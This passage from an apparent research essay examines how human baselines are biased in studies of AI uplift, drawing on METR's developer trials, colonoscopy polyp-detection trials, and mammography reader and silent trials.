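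In a blog post, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) found a similar pattern in the second trial. AI reduced task time by about 6% across the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. The estimated saving also varied between developers, with a maximum of 25%. The difference between the two kinds of task is only suggestive, because TFD chose the one-hour cut-off after some experimentation, preferring one that gave a larger difference, and did not assess the uncertainty of the estimates.

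TFD then made a rough allowance for the missing work. If half of the tasks and developers were missing, and AI would have helped them about as much as it helped those at the top of the observed range, the overall saving would be about 20%. TFD chose values that favoured a large saving and does not offer the figure as a best guess. It could be too high, partly because METR's survey counted developers who withheld some tasks, and those tasks could be far fewer than half of the total. It could also be too low, because the missing tasks may have suited AI better than any in the data. For example, the developer who expected to spend 2 hours instead of 20 was describing a saving of 90%.

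METR notes that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, which limits the bias. But the missing developers are probably the heaviest users of AI, whose productivity matters most to anyone trying to predict AI's effects.

### Effort on the tasks without AI

On the tasks that stayed in the trials, developers may also have worked faster than usual out of rivalry or slower out of reluctance.

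Developers in the first trial had some reason to compete with the AI. They were experts in the code they maintained, and one said that in a very specialised part of it "there is no way agent mode can do better than me." But as a group they had forecast that the AI would save them about a quarter of their time, so they did not expect to beat it. METR paid them by the hour, with no bonus for finishing quickly, and the result had no obvious bearing on anyone's job.

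Rivalry would also have had to be very strong to explain the result. If AI made no difference, developers would have had to cut their times without it by 16% to produce a 19% slowdown (1 − 1/1.19). If AI saved the 24% they had forecast, they would have had to cut them by 36% (1 − 0.76/1.19). Klehe and Anderson's participants spent about 25% less time on each price when an experimenter watched them, but only for five minutes. A larger gain across tasks that averaged two hours seems very unlikely. A gain of a few per cent is quite possible, however, and because the confidence interval for the slowdown starts at 2%, that would leave open whether AI slowed developers down at all.

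The screen recordings provide a little evidence about effort. Developers were idle for a somewhat larger share of the time on tasks with AI. They may have concentrated harder without AI, or they may have become distracted while waiting for it to finish; one developer went on Twitter while waiting. Developers could also choose the order of their tasks after the coin flips had decided which ones allowed AI, so they could have saved the tasks without AI for when they had the most energy. Nobody reported doing so, but Becker and colleagues could not rule it out.

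In the second trial, reluctance seems more likely than rivalry. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. If reluctance made the new developers 5% slower without AI, their measured saving of 4% would actually be a loss of about 1%. If rivalry made them 5% faster, the true saving would be about 9%.

The developers may also have been out of practice, since Becker and colleagues point out that developers' skills without AI may weaken as they use it more. If so, their times without AI would accurately reflect what they could do in late 2025, but would overestimate how long they would have taken if they had never used AI.

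Neither trial can separate these possibilities, because every developer who worked without AI knew about the comparison. There is good evidence that knowing about the trial changed which tasks and people entered the second baseline, but little evidence about whether it changed anyone's speed.

### Replacing the group without AI

METR proposed six other ways to study the problem, three of which keep people working without AI. Shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, might persuade more developers to accept random assignment. Giving everyone a fixed task would prevent developers from withholding tasks, though they could still refuse to take part, and the task might be unlike their usual work. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would reduce selective submission, but METR expects it to put off more developers and make the estimate less precise.

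The other three are questionnaires, records of ordinary work, and tests of AI agents working alone. Between the February 2026 announcement and mid-November, *Notes*, METR's list of research updates, lists no new trial in which a group worked without AI.

METR (2026) had already tried using records of ordinary work. A language model read 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions by seven METR staff and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work without AI. The estimates implied that AI made the seven between 1.5 and 13 times as fast on those tasks. The human baseline is thus the model's estimate, which was typically within a factor of two or three of human estimates in a check on 34 samples. The selection problem is also reversed, because the transcripts contain only work that people chose to do with AI. METR therefore treats the results as a soft upper limit,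 but it considers the trial's estimates a probable lower limit. The two limits do not form a usable range because they come from different people doing different work.

The transcripts also showed a problem that better recruitment would not solve. In a sample of eight pieces of work by one staff member, almost half was work they would not have done without AI. Nobody would normally do such tasks by hand, so it is unclear what their human baseline should be. To address this, *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) distinguishes AI's benefit on the tasks people did before they had it, its benefit on the tasks they do now, and the increase in the value of their work. The increase in value falls between the other two. If AI saves 18 hours on a 20-hour task that a developer would never have done by hand, those 18 hours overstate the value AI has added.

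Questionnaires are cheap to run, but they measure what people believe about their baseline. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent thought AI made them three times as fast and made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value, possibly because they knew how wrong the developers' estimates in the first trial had been.

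The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. If that is even roughly right, it helps explain why $50 an hour did not attract enough people to work without AI. METR considers this evidence weak because the choice was hypothetical and a language model had estimated the salaries. METR suggests making the choice real in future by taking AI away from some respondents for a month.

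*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also studied AI's effect at Anthropic. Using performance data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. Comparing the company with its own past avoids asking anyone to give up AI, but other things also changed over the same period. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

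The newest experiment returns to random assignment but gives everyone AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, participants had eight hours to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast. People have much less reason to refuse this trial or hold back work from it, though those who get the older model may still feel disadvantaged. But the baseline is now people working with an earlier AI, so the pilot cannot show how much faster either group was than people working without AI.

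## Endoscopists in trials of AI polyp detection

Developers in METR's trial could keep tasks out of it, but hospital doctors mostly examine whichever patient comes next. In trials of AI for colonoscopy, excluded cases are therefore less of a concern than how carefully doctors look when they know the AI is off. The evidence on this is indirect because nobody randomly varied what the doctors knew about the AI, though one trial used a sham control to hide whether the AI was running.

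During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly withdraws the camera while inspecting the lining. The aim is to find and remove polyps, especially adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Detection software analyses the video live and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, sometimes also playing a sound. Trials usually measure the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. Downes, Dadswell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy* that a higher rate goes with a lower risk of cancer appearing between examinations, although the AI trials did not measure cancers.

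Most of these trials are uplift studies, and the detection rate in the group without AI is the human baseline.

### Doctors who know when the AI is off

The same doctors usually examine patients both with and without the AI. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Quality Control System and Adenoma Detection Rates During Routine Colonoscopy*, describe a typical procedure, used in a trial at six Chinese centres. A staff assistant opened a sealed envelope as each examination began, and the doctor learned whether the AI would be used. Patients, pathologists and statisticians did not know. In a European trial, Kader, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *A novel cloud-based artificial intelligence for real-time detection of colorectal neoplasia*, also told doctors just before the procedure and considered blinding them unfeasible. Another trial, *A computer-aided system improves the performance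 of endoscopists in detecting colorectal polyps*, kept its doctors unaware of the study's design and aims. They still knew when the AI was on, and they could probably guess its design and aims because a second monitor was lit during some withdrawals of the scope and dark during others.

A doctor who knows that an examination is the unaided comparison might look harder to show that experience is as good as software, or might relax because the AI's result is the one that matters. In tandem trials, doctors inspect the same bowel twice, so they also know that the second pass may reveal what they missed on the first. MDedge's *AI-based CADe outperforms high-definition white light colonoscopy* quotes the researchers behind one such trial, who thought that being observed might have influenced the doctors, or that the doctors might have come to rely too much on the AI, but could not say whether the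 result was too high or too low.

In a review of 21 randomised trials, doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.0% of patients on average when using AI and 35.9% without it, a gain of 8.1 percentage points. If doctors were less careful with control patients and so missed the only adenoma in 4 of every 100, about half of that gain would come from the drop in care rather than the AI.

### The effect of an observer in Montreal

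Taghiakbari, Coman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Observer (Hawthorne) Effect on Adenoma Detection Rates*, estimated how much observation alone can change how often doctors find adenomas. At one Montreal centre, a research assistant watched and filmed 327 colonoscopies and recorded each step. Another 360 colonoscopies took place without an observer. Doctors found adenomas in 39.4% of the observed examinations and 28.3% of the others.

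After adjustment for patient differences, the odds of finding an adenoma were 1.51 times as high under observation (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 2.17). From a starting rate of 28.3%, that is a rise of about 9 percentage points (interval 1 to 18). The 9-point estimate is slightly larger than the average gain from AI. Taghiakbari and colleagues suggest observation as an alternative to advanced devices.

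The observer was not assigned at random, so the observed patients may have had more adenomas for reasons the adjustment missed. The study also did not involve AI, but a clinical trial adds much the same kind of observation and documentation to ordinary work. If being watched raised detection equally in both groups of a trial, the effect would cancel out, as in the flu vaccination trial. But detection may rise more in the group without AI, because watched doctors may find some adenomas that the software would otherwise have pointed out. The trial would then understate how much AI helps an unwatched doctor.

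### A sham system in Sichuan

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of a deep-learning computer-aided detection system on adenoma detection during colonoscopy*, kept both doctors and patients from knowing who was in the control group. At a hospital in Sichuan, they randomly assigned patients to colonoscopy with the real detection system or a sham one. The doctor worked from the ordinary endoscopy screen. The system's output appeared on a second monitor that only an observer could see, and the observer told the doctor about the alerts.

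Doctors found adenomas in 165 of 484 patients with the real system (34%) and 132 of 478 with the sham (28%). The difference was 6.5 percentage points, with an interval from roughly 1 to 12. The polyps that doctors missed and the software found were generally small, flat and similar in colour to their surroundings. Many lay partly behind a fold or at the edge of the view. This supports the simple explanation that the software detected polyps that are hard for people to see.

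The blinding may have been imperfect. When an alert led to a polyp the doctor had overlooked, the doctor had good reason to think the real system was on. An observer who could tell real from sham output might also have reported the real output with more conviction. Asking doctors after each examination which system they thought was running would show how often they could tell.

The sham does not remove two other sources of bias. An observer was present in both groups, so if the Montreal estimate is right, 28% could be well above what these doctors found in ordinary work. But doctors who thought the AI might be on could have searched less carefully and waited for an alert. Because the sham gave no useful alerts, the control rate would then be lower than if the doctors had known they had no help. A third group of patients, whose doctors knew that no AI was running, would have shown the size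 of this second effect.

AusDoc's *AI beats gastroenterologists in adenoma detection* names the program as EndoScreener and notes that researchers had already tested it without blinding. In that 2019 trial, according to the review *Advancing Colorectal Cancer Screening*, detection was 29.1% with AI and 20.3% without, a gain of 8.8 points, compared with 6.5 in the blinded trial. The endoscopists' knowledge of which group each patient was in may account for the 2.3-point difference, but the margin of error on that difference is almost 8 points either way, so it could also have had no effect or a much larger one. The detection rate without AI differed more, and was about 7 points higher in the blinded trial. That is hard to put down to chance, but different patients could explain it as well as harder work could.

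Wang and colleagues blinded the doctors in their trial of EndoScreener, one of the eight systems covered in a review by Downes and colleagues. The review calls all the AI detection studies "unblinded", which could be correct for the studies it included but is wrong for the field as a whole. It is still a fair warning about the rest of the evidence, since nearly every other estimate comes from doctors who knew what they were comparing.

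### Open trials with large gains and with none

Results vary widely among the open trials. The largest gain in the table comes from a 2020 trial led by Alessandro Repici, also summarised in *Advancing Colorectal Cancer Screening*. The two smallest come from *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* (Maas, Rath and colleagues, 2024) and from a trial of 1,373 people in the conference collection *Late‐breaking trials in IBD*.

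| Trial | Doctor knew the group | With AI | Without AI | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repici, 2020 | Yes | 54.8% | 40.4% | 14.4 |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | 32.7% | 22.6% | 10.1 |
| EndoScreener, 2019 | Yes | 29.1% | 20.3% | 8.8 |
| Kader and colleagues | Yes | 43.2% | 35.9% | 7.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | No | 34.1% | 27.6% | 6.5 |
| *Late‐breaking trials in IBD* | Not stated | 54.7% | 53.9% | 0.8 |
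| Maas and colleagues | Yes | 38.4% | 37.7% | 0.7 |

Maas and colleagues had planned for doctors without AI to find adenomas in 18% of patients, but the actual rate was 37.7%. This gap is poor evidence that doctors tried harder because they were being compared with an AI, since differences between patients explain it better. The 18% came from the Chinese trial of 2019, the only one of its kind then available, whose patients had few adenomas. In the new trial, at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada, about 40% of patients were there for surveillance, which usually means that doctors had found polyps in them before. Without AI, doctors found adenomas in about 44% of the surveillance patients but only 28% of those who came because of symptoms or for another diagnostic reason.

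The trial also does not show that the software failed. With 497 patients, the interval for the gain runs from −7.8 to 9.3 points, which includes the average gain of 8.1 points from earlier trials.

Liu and colleagues provide a better check, like the comparison with earlier years that Saretsky used for teachers. The average detection rate at the participating centres was 24% over the 12 months before the trial, and the control group's rate during the trial was 22.6%, with a margin of error of about 3 points. If the earlier patients were similar, knowing about the trial hardly changed unaided detection, and a small drop in effort would explain only 1 or 2 of the 10 points gained with AI. The comparison does not rule out extra effort in the AI group. Besides marking polyps, the software also prompted doctors to slow down and to clean areas they could not see properly.

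The time doctors spend withdrawing the camera is a rough measure of effort. In the trial by Maas and colleagues, the median was 9.2 minutes with AI and 9.0 without. Kader and colleagues found no difference in withdrawal time among examinations that found no polyps, which is the fairest comparison because removing polyps takes time. Liu and colleagues found that each extra minute was associated with 25% higher odds of finding an adenoma. At that rate, the 12-second difference between Maas's medians would raise detection from 36% to about 37%. So the gains with AI do not seem to come from doctors rushing the control examinations, although doctors could have spent the same time looking less attentively.

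### Smaller gains in routine practice

The benefit often disappears outside randomised trials. *Computer-aided detection for colorectal neoplasia in randomized and non-randomized studies* reports that conflicting meta-analyses have caused confusion in clinical practice. The pooled randomised trials showed a 24% relative increase in detection, whereas many observational studies found no improvement. Maas and colleagues describe two examples in which detection did not rise significantly. In one, a centre used AI for every colonoscopy without giving doctors special instructions. In the other, a busy referral hospital did the same and compared the results with its earlier records.

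AI appears to help endoscopists less in routine practice than in trials. If the main effect of observation in trials were to make everyone more careful, the opposite should happen, because unwatched doctors would leave more polyps for AI to find. Maas and colleagues suggest that doctors may be especially careful with AI when they are in a trial, and that this wore off in their own study because it lasted almost two years. Another possibility is that doctors in trials do worse than usual without AI. Either effect would inflate the gain measured in trials.

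The sham trial is evidence that the first explanation is incomplete, because its doctors did not know which patients were in the AI group and so could not give them extra care. It is less informative about the second explanation, since doctors in both groups might have been waiting for alerts.

Factors other than what doctors know may explain some of the gap. Maas and colleagues required doctors in the AI group to use the software throughout withdrawal, while doctors in ordinary practice can ignore it. In studies that compare one period with another, a change in patients can also look like an effect of AI or cancel out a real one.

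Earlier records have one advantage as a baseline, because the doctors did not know their examinations would be compared with an AI's. In *Clinical evaluation of a real-time artificial intelligence-based polyp detection system* (2022), Quan, Wei and colleagues had six American doctors each perform 50 colonoscopies with AI, then compared the results with 50 consecutive colonoscopies by each doctor from the year before. Among screening patients, detection was 43.7% with AI and 37.8% in the old records, a difference that chance could easily explain. In this design, knowing about the study could affect only the examinations done with AI. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that taking part may have changed how the doctors behaved, and any extra care would appear as a benefit of the software.

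### Lower unaided detection in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) supports the idea that control groups do worse than usual. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial of screening. The software switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The study compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before the change and the three months after it. It left out the first 100 at each centre, when doctors were still getting used to the system.

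The unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% in 795 examinations to 22.4% in 648. This fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. On days with AI, the rate was 25.3%.

A trial that began after the AI arrived would compare a detection rate of 25.3% with AI against 22.4% without it, a gain of 2.9 points. The rate with AI was 3.1 points lower than the earlier rate of 28.4%. Neither difference is clearly distinct from zero, but together they show how a shifted baseline could make a loss look like a gain. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the same kind of shift may have inflated the results of other randomised trials.

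### Whether the doctors lost skill

The patients changed as well as the doctors, so the "deskilling" in the paper's title may not be the only explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists time trends, case mix and season as other possible explanations. The most specific concern is that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. People who had been able to wait may have had fewer adenomas. Adjusting for age and sex would not fully correct for this, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

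The fall was largest at the two centres with the highest earlier rates, including one that dropped 12 percentage points from 39.7%. Budzyń and colleagues accept that regression to the mean could explain this. Detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, though the men's decline could be chance.

If the doctors had only become careless on days without AI, their detection rate on days with it should have stayed at 28.4% or risen, but it was 25.3%. In *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, which pooled 48 randomised trials, the system used in Poland raised detection by 26%. The same increase would have taken the Polish doctors to about 36%. Something therefore seems to have lowered detection on both kinds of day, possibly a general decline in how doctors searched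 or a change in the patients.

Even if the doctors really did find less, they are unlikely to have lost much skill in three months, since they had almost 28 years of experience on average. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that reliance on AI may leave doctors less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment on mammograms in which detection fell when people expected AI support, which is closer to an information effect than anything in the Polish data. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) instead propose "skill reallocation", in which doctors who can count on the software give less attention to spotting polyps and more to exposing the whole lining and deciding which growths matter. That might be a sensible way to work with AI, but it would still lower the unaided baseline.

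The doctors' knowledge of the comparison could also have affected the results. The earlier examinations took place before the trial began and the later ones during it, and doctors could see whether the AI was on. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of exposure to AI from the effect of being in a trial of it. However, the trial was about screening, and these were diagnostic patients, so the doctors may not have thought of them as a comparison group. In a reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their work as "hypothesis-generating" and call for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

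A Norwegian study has since found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The outcome was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp they estimated to be at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, but after adjustment the final rate was almost the same as the first. The interval for the experienced doctors is still consistent with a lasting fall of about 5 points. Pedersen and colleagues also mention a three-year study in which detection without AI did not fall after AI was introduced, though doctors' growing experience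 could have hidden a loss.

The Norwegian and Polish results can both be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when Pedersen and colleagues measured their final rate, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on some days and not others. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, it would be easy to miss in a study that measures doctors after they stop, but it would affect most randomised trials, because their doctors keep switching between examining patients with AI and without it.

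## Shadow trials and reader studies in medicine

The colonoscopy trials measured how much AI helps doctors. To find out whether an AI can match doctors who work alone, researchers need a human baseline made without the AI, which they usually get from a reader study or a shadow trial. In a reader study, doctors judge a prepared set of cases and know that it is a test. In a shadow trial, the baseline is the decisions that staff make about their own patients while the AI's output stays hidden. A reader study comes closer to measuring maximum performance and a shadow trial typical performance, but knowing about the comparison could shift either. Most of the evidence is indirect because it comes from comparing tests with ordinary work, not from varying what doctors know about an AI.

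### A prepared set of scans

Conditions in a reader study can be far from those of a normal working day. *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI* (Jones, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) describes training 43 mammogram readers to interpret a shortened type of MRI scan. The test set had 125 scans, 72 from a consecutive series of women at high risk and 53 added to supply more cancers. In total, 55 of the women (44%) had cancer, whereas ordinary breast screening finds about seven cancers per 1,000 women. The readers saw no clinical history or earlier images, and the researchers told them to expect more cancers than usual.

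Researchers enrich test sets this way because cancer is rare. At seven cancers per 1,000 women, an unenriched set would need almost 8,000 women to include 55 cancers.

### The same mammograms in the clinic and in a test

*The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008) tested whether radiologists perform the same in a reader study as at work. Nine experienced radiologists rated mammograms that they had already read in the clinic, mixed with others that none of them had read. The researchers compared these ratings with the original decisions on whether to call each woman back for more tests. On average, the radiologists had performed better in the clinic than in the test (p = 0.035), and they had differed less from one another there (p < 0.01).

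If this laboratory effect is general, an AI that beats radiologists in a reader study has beaten them while they were performing below their usual standard. The difference in spread matters too, because developers often report what share of doctors their system outperforms. If radiologists' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, a model that scores 3 points above their average beats 84% of them. If a test doubles the standard deviation to 6 points, a model with the same lead beats only 69%.

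Other studies found the opposite effect on accuracy. In *Screening Mammography*, Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) had ten expert readers in Australia each reread 200 of their own past cases, and overall accuracy was somewhat higher in the test than in the clinic. *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set and Performance* (Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which six radiologists missed 30% of the cancers that researchers had slipped into their clinical work, but only 12% of the same cancers in a test where half the cases were cancers.

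The choice of cases can bias such a comparison. Soh and colleagues designed each set to include ten cancers that the reader had caught in the clinic and ten that the reader had missed, although five of the ten sets ended up with fewer missed ones. In a complete set, the reader's clinical detection rate was therefore 50%. Some of those misses were probably bad luck, and the reader would catch them on a second look without trying any harder. This is regression to the mean again, and it could account for much of the apparent improvement. A set containing only cancers caught in the clinic would have the opposite bias, because the clinical detection rate would be 100% and the test rate could not be higher.

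The data from Miglioretti and colleagues show how much depends on the cases. They gave 83 American radiologists test sets of about 110 mammograms and compared the results with clinical records in two ways. In the table, sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom radiologists recalled, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom they did not recall. (For the test scores in the first row, an expert panel's judgement of who needed recalling replaced the cancer diagnosis.)

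| Comparison | Sensitivity, clinic | Sensitivity, test | Specificity, clinic | Specificity, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same radiologists, different mammograms | 87% | 69% | 91% | 74% |
| Same mammograms, mostly different radiologists | 73–83% | 72–83% | 47–62% | 62–69% |

In the first row, radiologists did worse in the test, but in the second row their sensitivity was about the same in both settings and their specificity was higher in the test. The simplest explanation is that the test mammograms in the first row were much harder than average, so that row mostly measures the difficulty of the images.

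Scores also varied more in the test. Radiologists' specificity ranged from 72% to 98% in the clinic and from 30% to 97% in the test, too wide a range to be due to chance alone. The test also ranked radiologists differently than the clinic did. The rank correlation between the two was only about 0.15 for both sensitivity and specificity with all the sets combined, though it reached 0.46 for sensitivity on sets with fewer and subtler cancers. A model that beats the top tenth of radiologists in a reader study has therefore not necessarily beaten those who perform best in the clinic.

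### Several causes at once

Gur and colleagues compared readings of the same mammograms, so differences in image difficulty cannot explain their result. But much else about the task changed at once: the test contained more abnormal cases than a normal day's work, no patient's care depended on the answers, and the radiologists knew they were in a study.

The radiologists' tools differed too. Soh and colleagues point out that computer-aided diagnosis, an older form of detection software, was available only for the clinical readings. The best-known evidence that radiologists do worse in a test may therefore partly reflect the lack of this software.

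Researchers have tried to isolate some of these causes. In *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall* (2016), 33 radiologists looked for signs of cancer in the same 47 chest X-rays, and those led to expect more disease reported more of it. But *Radiology*, a news report from Health Imaging, describes a study in which expectations had no detectable effect on experts' accuracy. The researchers in that study acknowledged that the radiologists might not have believed the disease rate they were given.

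Doctors could be readier to recall women when the recalls have no consequences. In *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, five readers who could recall as many women as they liked recalled between 18.5% and 34% of them, compared with a clinical standard of 10% for a first screening. The researchers suggest that the readers recalled more women because they knew nobody would really be called back, expected more cancers than usual, and didn't have the earlier images. If the set did contain more cancers, some of the extra recalls were correct.

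Recalling more women raises sensitivity and lowers specificity even if the reader's skill stays the same. If a comparison reports only one of these measures, a change in caution could look like a change in ability.

Where radiologists take a test seems to matter little. *Radiologist Self-training* compared 325 readings of test sets at workshops with 237 at radiologists' own workplaces and found no significant difference in performance. All the readers knew they were being tested, though, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of that knowledge.

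### Control readers for an AI that did not exist

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) provides a small amount of direct evidence. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart. For the first session, the researchers told them they would work without AI as the control group. To encourage effort, the researchers also said they would compare the radiologists' performance with one another's, but they never did. In the later sessions, the radiologists saw results that they thought came from real AI programs. The researchers had written these results themselves and made 12 of them wrong.

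In one session the radiologists believed that the AI's results would stay on file, and in another that the researchers would delete them. The results were identical, so any difference came from what the radiologists believed. When the AI wrongly called a healthy patient abnormal, radiologists recommended a follow-up scan 86% of the time if they thought the result would be kept and 80.5% if they thought it would be deleted (p = 0.03). Bernstein and colleagues suggest that disagreeing with an AI feels riskier when there is a record of the disagreement.

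The finding is fragile because it comes from five radiologists and eight X-rays. The gap of 5.5 percentage points is about two of 40 decisions. The researchers had also excluded a sixth radiologist, who did not fully believe the cover story and guessed that the study might be about the readers' own behaviour.

All the radiologists heard the same thing before the first session, so the study cannot show how being a control group affected them. But it illustrates how easily a reader study can introduce rivalry, because a researcher who wanted only to motivate the readers did so by comparing them with a machine and encouraging them to beat their colleagues.

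### A silent trial of kidney scans

A shadow trial uses real patients, so it avoids the artificial cases and the missing consequences. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail a trial of a model that uses ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. Many cases clear up on their own, and the model estimates which ones will need surgery.

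The researchers first trained the model on past scans. It had an AUC of 0.90 on scans held back from training. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen case that needed surgery higher than a randomly chosen case that did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

From August to December 2020, the clinical team assessed and treated children as usual. A separate research team ran the ultrasound images from each visit through the model and recorded its predictions, which the clinicians did not see. The researchers later added patient details and the clinicians' decisions on whether to operate, then compared the predictions with those decisions.

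The AUC fell to 0.50, and the model classified every kidney as obstructed. The main cause was that the image files were in a different format from those used in training. Converting them raised the AUC to 0.85. After retraining, the model reached about 0.91 in a second silent trial with new patients. Because the output was hidden, no child's treatment depended on the faulty version.

The trial was therefore a good test of the software, but it did not produce a score for the doctors. Kwong and colleagues describe no procedure for settling disagreements between the model and the surgeons. They counted a kidney as obstructed if the child had surgery, so any disagreement counted as an error by the model.

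### When the doctor's decision is the right answer

Suppose surgeons operate on 20 of 100 infants, and two of the 20 would have recovered without an operation. A perfect model would flag the other 18. Its sensitivity would be 90% when measured against the surgeons' decisions, while the surgeons' own sensitivity would be 100% however many unnecessary operations they performed. Kwong and colleagues acknowledge that the decision to operate can depend on a surgeon's judgement, a family's preferences and changes in guidelines. Those influences may have changed even between their two silent trials. In the first, 30% of the children had surgery, compared with 14% in the second, though the children in the second trial may have been less ill.

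Breast screening has a subtler version of the problem. In the Australian programme that supplied the cases for Soh and colleagues, two readers judge each mammogram independently. If both miss a cancer, the clinical audit does not count it as a miss, even when the next round of screening finds it. If the audit were the standard of truth, a hidden AI's correct detection of that cancer in the first round would be scored as a false alarm.

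Independent judges can help because they can find fault with the original doctor's decisions as well as the AI's. *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* describes a study in which ten clinicians each reviewed 80 past patient visits. For each visit, they saw a list of diagnoses and orders from one of two AI models or from the doctor who had treated the patient, without knowing which. They marked the items they disagreed with and noted anything missing. The doctors had made their decisions in ordinary care, when they presumably did not expect to be compared with an AI.

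The judges may still miss the same things as the doctors they judge. Simulated patients avoid this problem because the researchers decide the correct diagnosis in advance. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the AI made suggestions in every consultation, but physicians could see them in only some. Three adjudicators compared the physicians' and the AI's diagnoses with the correct answers, without knowing whether the physician had seen the suggestions. The researchers could score both the unaided physician and the AI on the same case. But the physicians could tell when they had no help, so being the comparison could still have affected their performance.

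### Hidden output and informed staff

A trial can be called "silent" whether or not the staff know about the AI. The definition in *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, for example, requires only that the AI's results stay out of the medical record and do not influence decisions.

Kwong and colleagues describe the clinicians in the kidney trial as blinded to the predictions, but the clinical team gave its views on the tool in meetings, and clinicians helped to set its target sensitivity and design its interface. Kwong and colleagues also recommend regular meetings between clinicians and researchers in future silent trials. This is sensible advice for building a useful tool, but such meetings make it much harder to obtain a baseline unaffected by clinicians' knowledge of the tool.

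Medical AI studies often don't report blinding. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* reviewed 142 studies in which people assessed the output of language models. Only 41 reported that the assessors were blinded to whether an answer came from a model or a person, 20 reported that they were not, and 80 gave no information. These figures cover the people who graded the answers and don't show how often shadow trials report what the staff knew.

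Staff who know a hidden system is assessing their patients might look at a scan twice, ask a colleague or order another test. The trial protocol *Assessing the Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection* warns that clinicians who work openly with AI may feel pressure to outperform it or may rely on it too much. Its researchers use a sham AI to prevent this, as in the Sichuan colonoscopy trial. Doctors in a shadow trial have no AI output to rely on, but they might still relax if they assume someone would step in when the AI found something serious.

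In the Montreal colonoscopy study, detection was about 9 percentage points higher under observation, which suggests that extra care could matter. The effect in a shadow trial may be much smaller, because an assistant stood in the room and filmed the Montreal examinations, whereas shadow software can run without anyone noticing.

Staff may also write more down when they know about the trial. Suppose doctors notice 80 of every 100 relevant problems but normally record only 60, because some are minor or already in the notes. If they record 70 during the trial, the human baseline rises by 10 percentage points although patients receive the same care. Even blinded reviewers would miss this, because they see only the record. The study of past primary care visits could have the opposite error, because a doctor who considered a diagnosis but didn't write it down could score lower than a model that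 lists everything.

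## Human answers that move towards or away from the AI's

A shadow trial hides one AI's output from staff, but they can still consult another on their phones. Participants in online studies can do the same without anyone in the room to notice. Copying from a chatbot is the most obvious way that human answers move towards an AI's. Some people's answers move away from the AI's because they reject its good advice when they know that others can see how much they rely on it.

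Suppose that 30% of the "human" answers on a test come from a model that is right 90% of the time. Unaided people give the other 70% and are right 60% of the time. The baseline then reads

0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 60 = 69%.

If the workers who used the model are otherwise like the rest, the unaided score would have been 60%. A new model that scores 65% would beat unaided people but fall below this baseline, because some of the workers copied from a better model.

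Workers who use a chatbot to save time will probably do so whether or not they know that researchers will compare them with an AI, so keeping the comparison secret would not stop them. Even if the comparison doesn't affect a baseline, the baseline can still fail to show what people can do alone.

### How often online workers use AI

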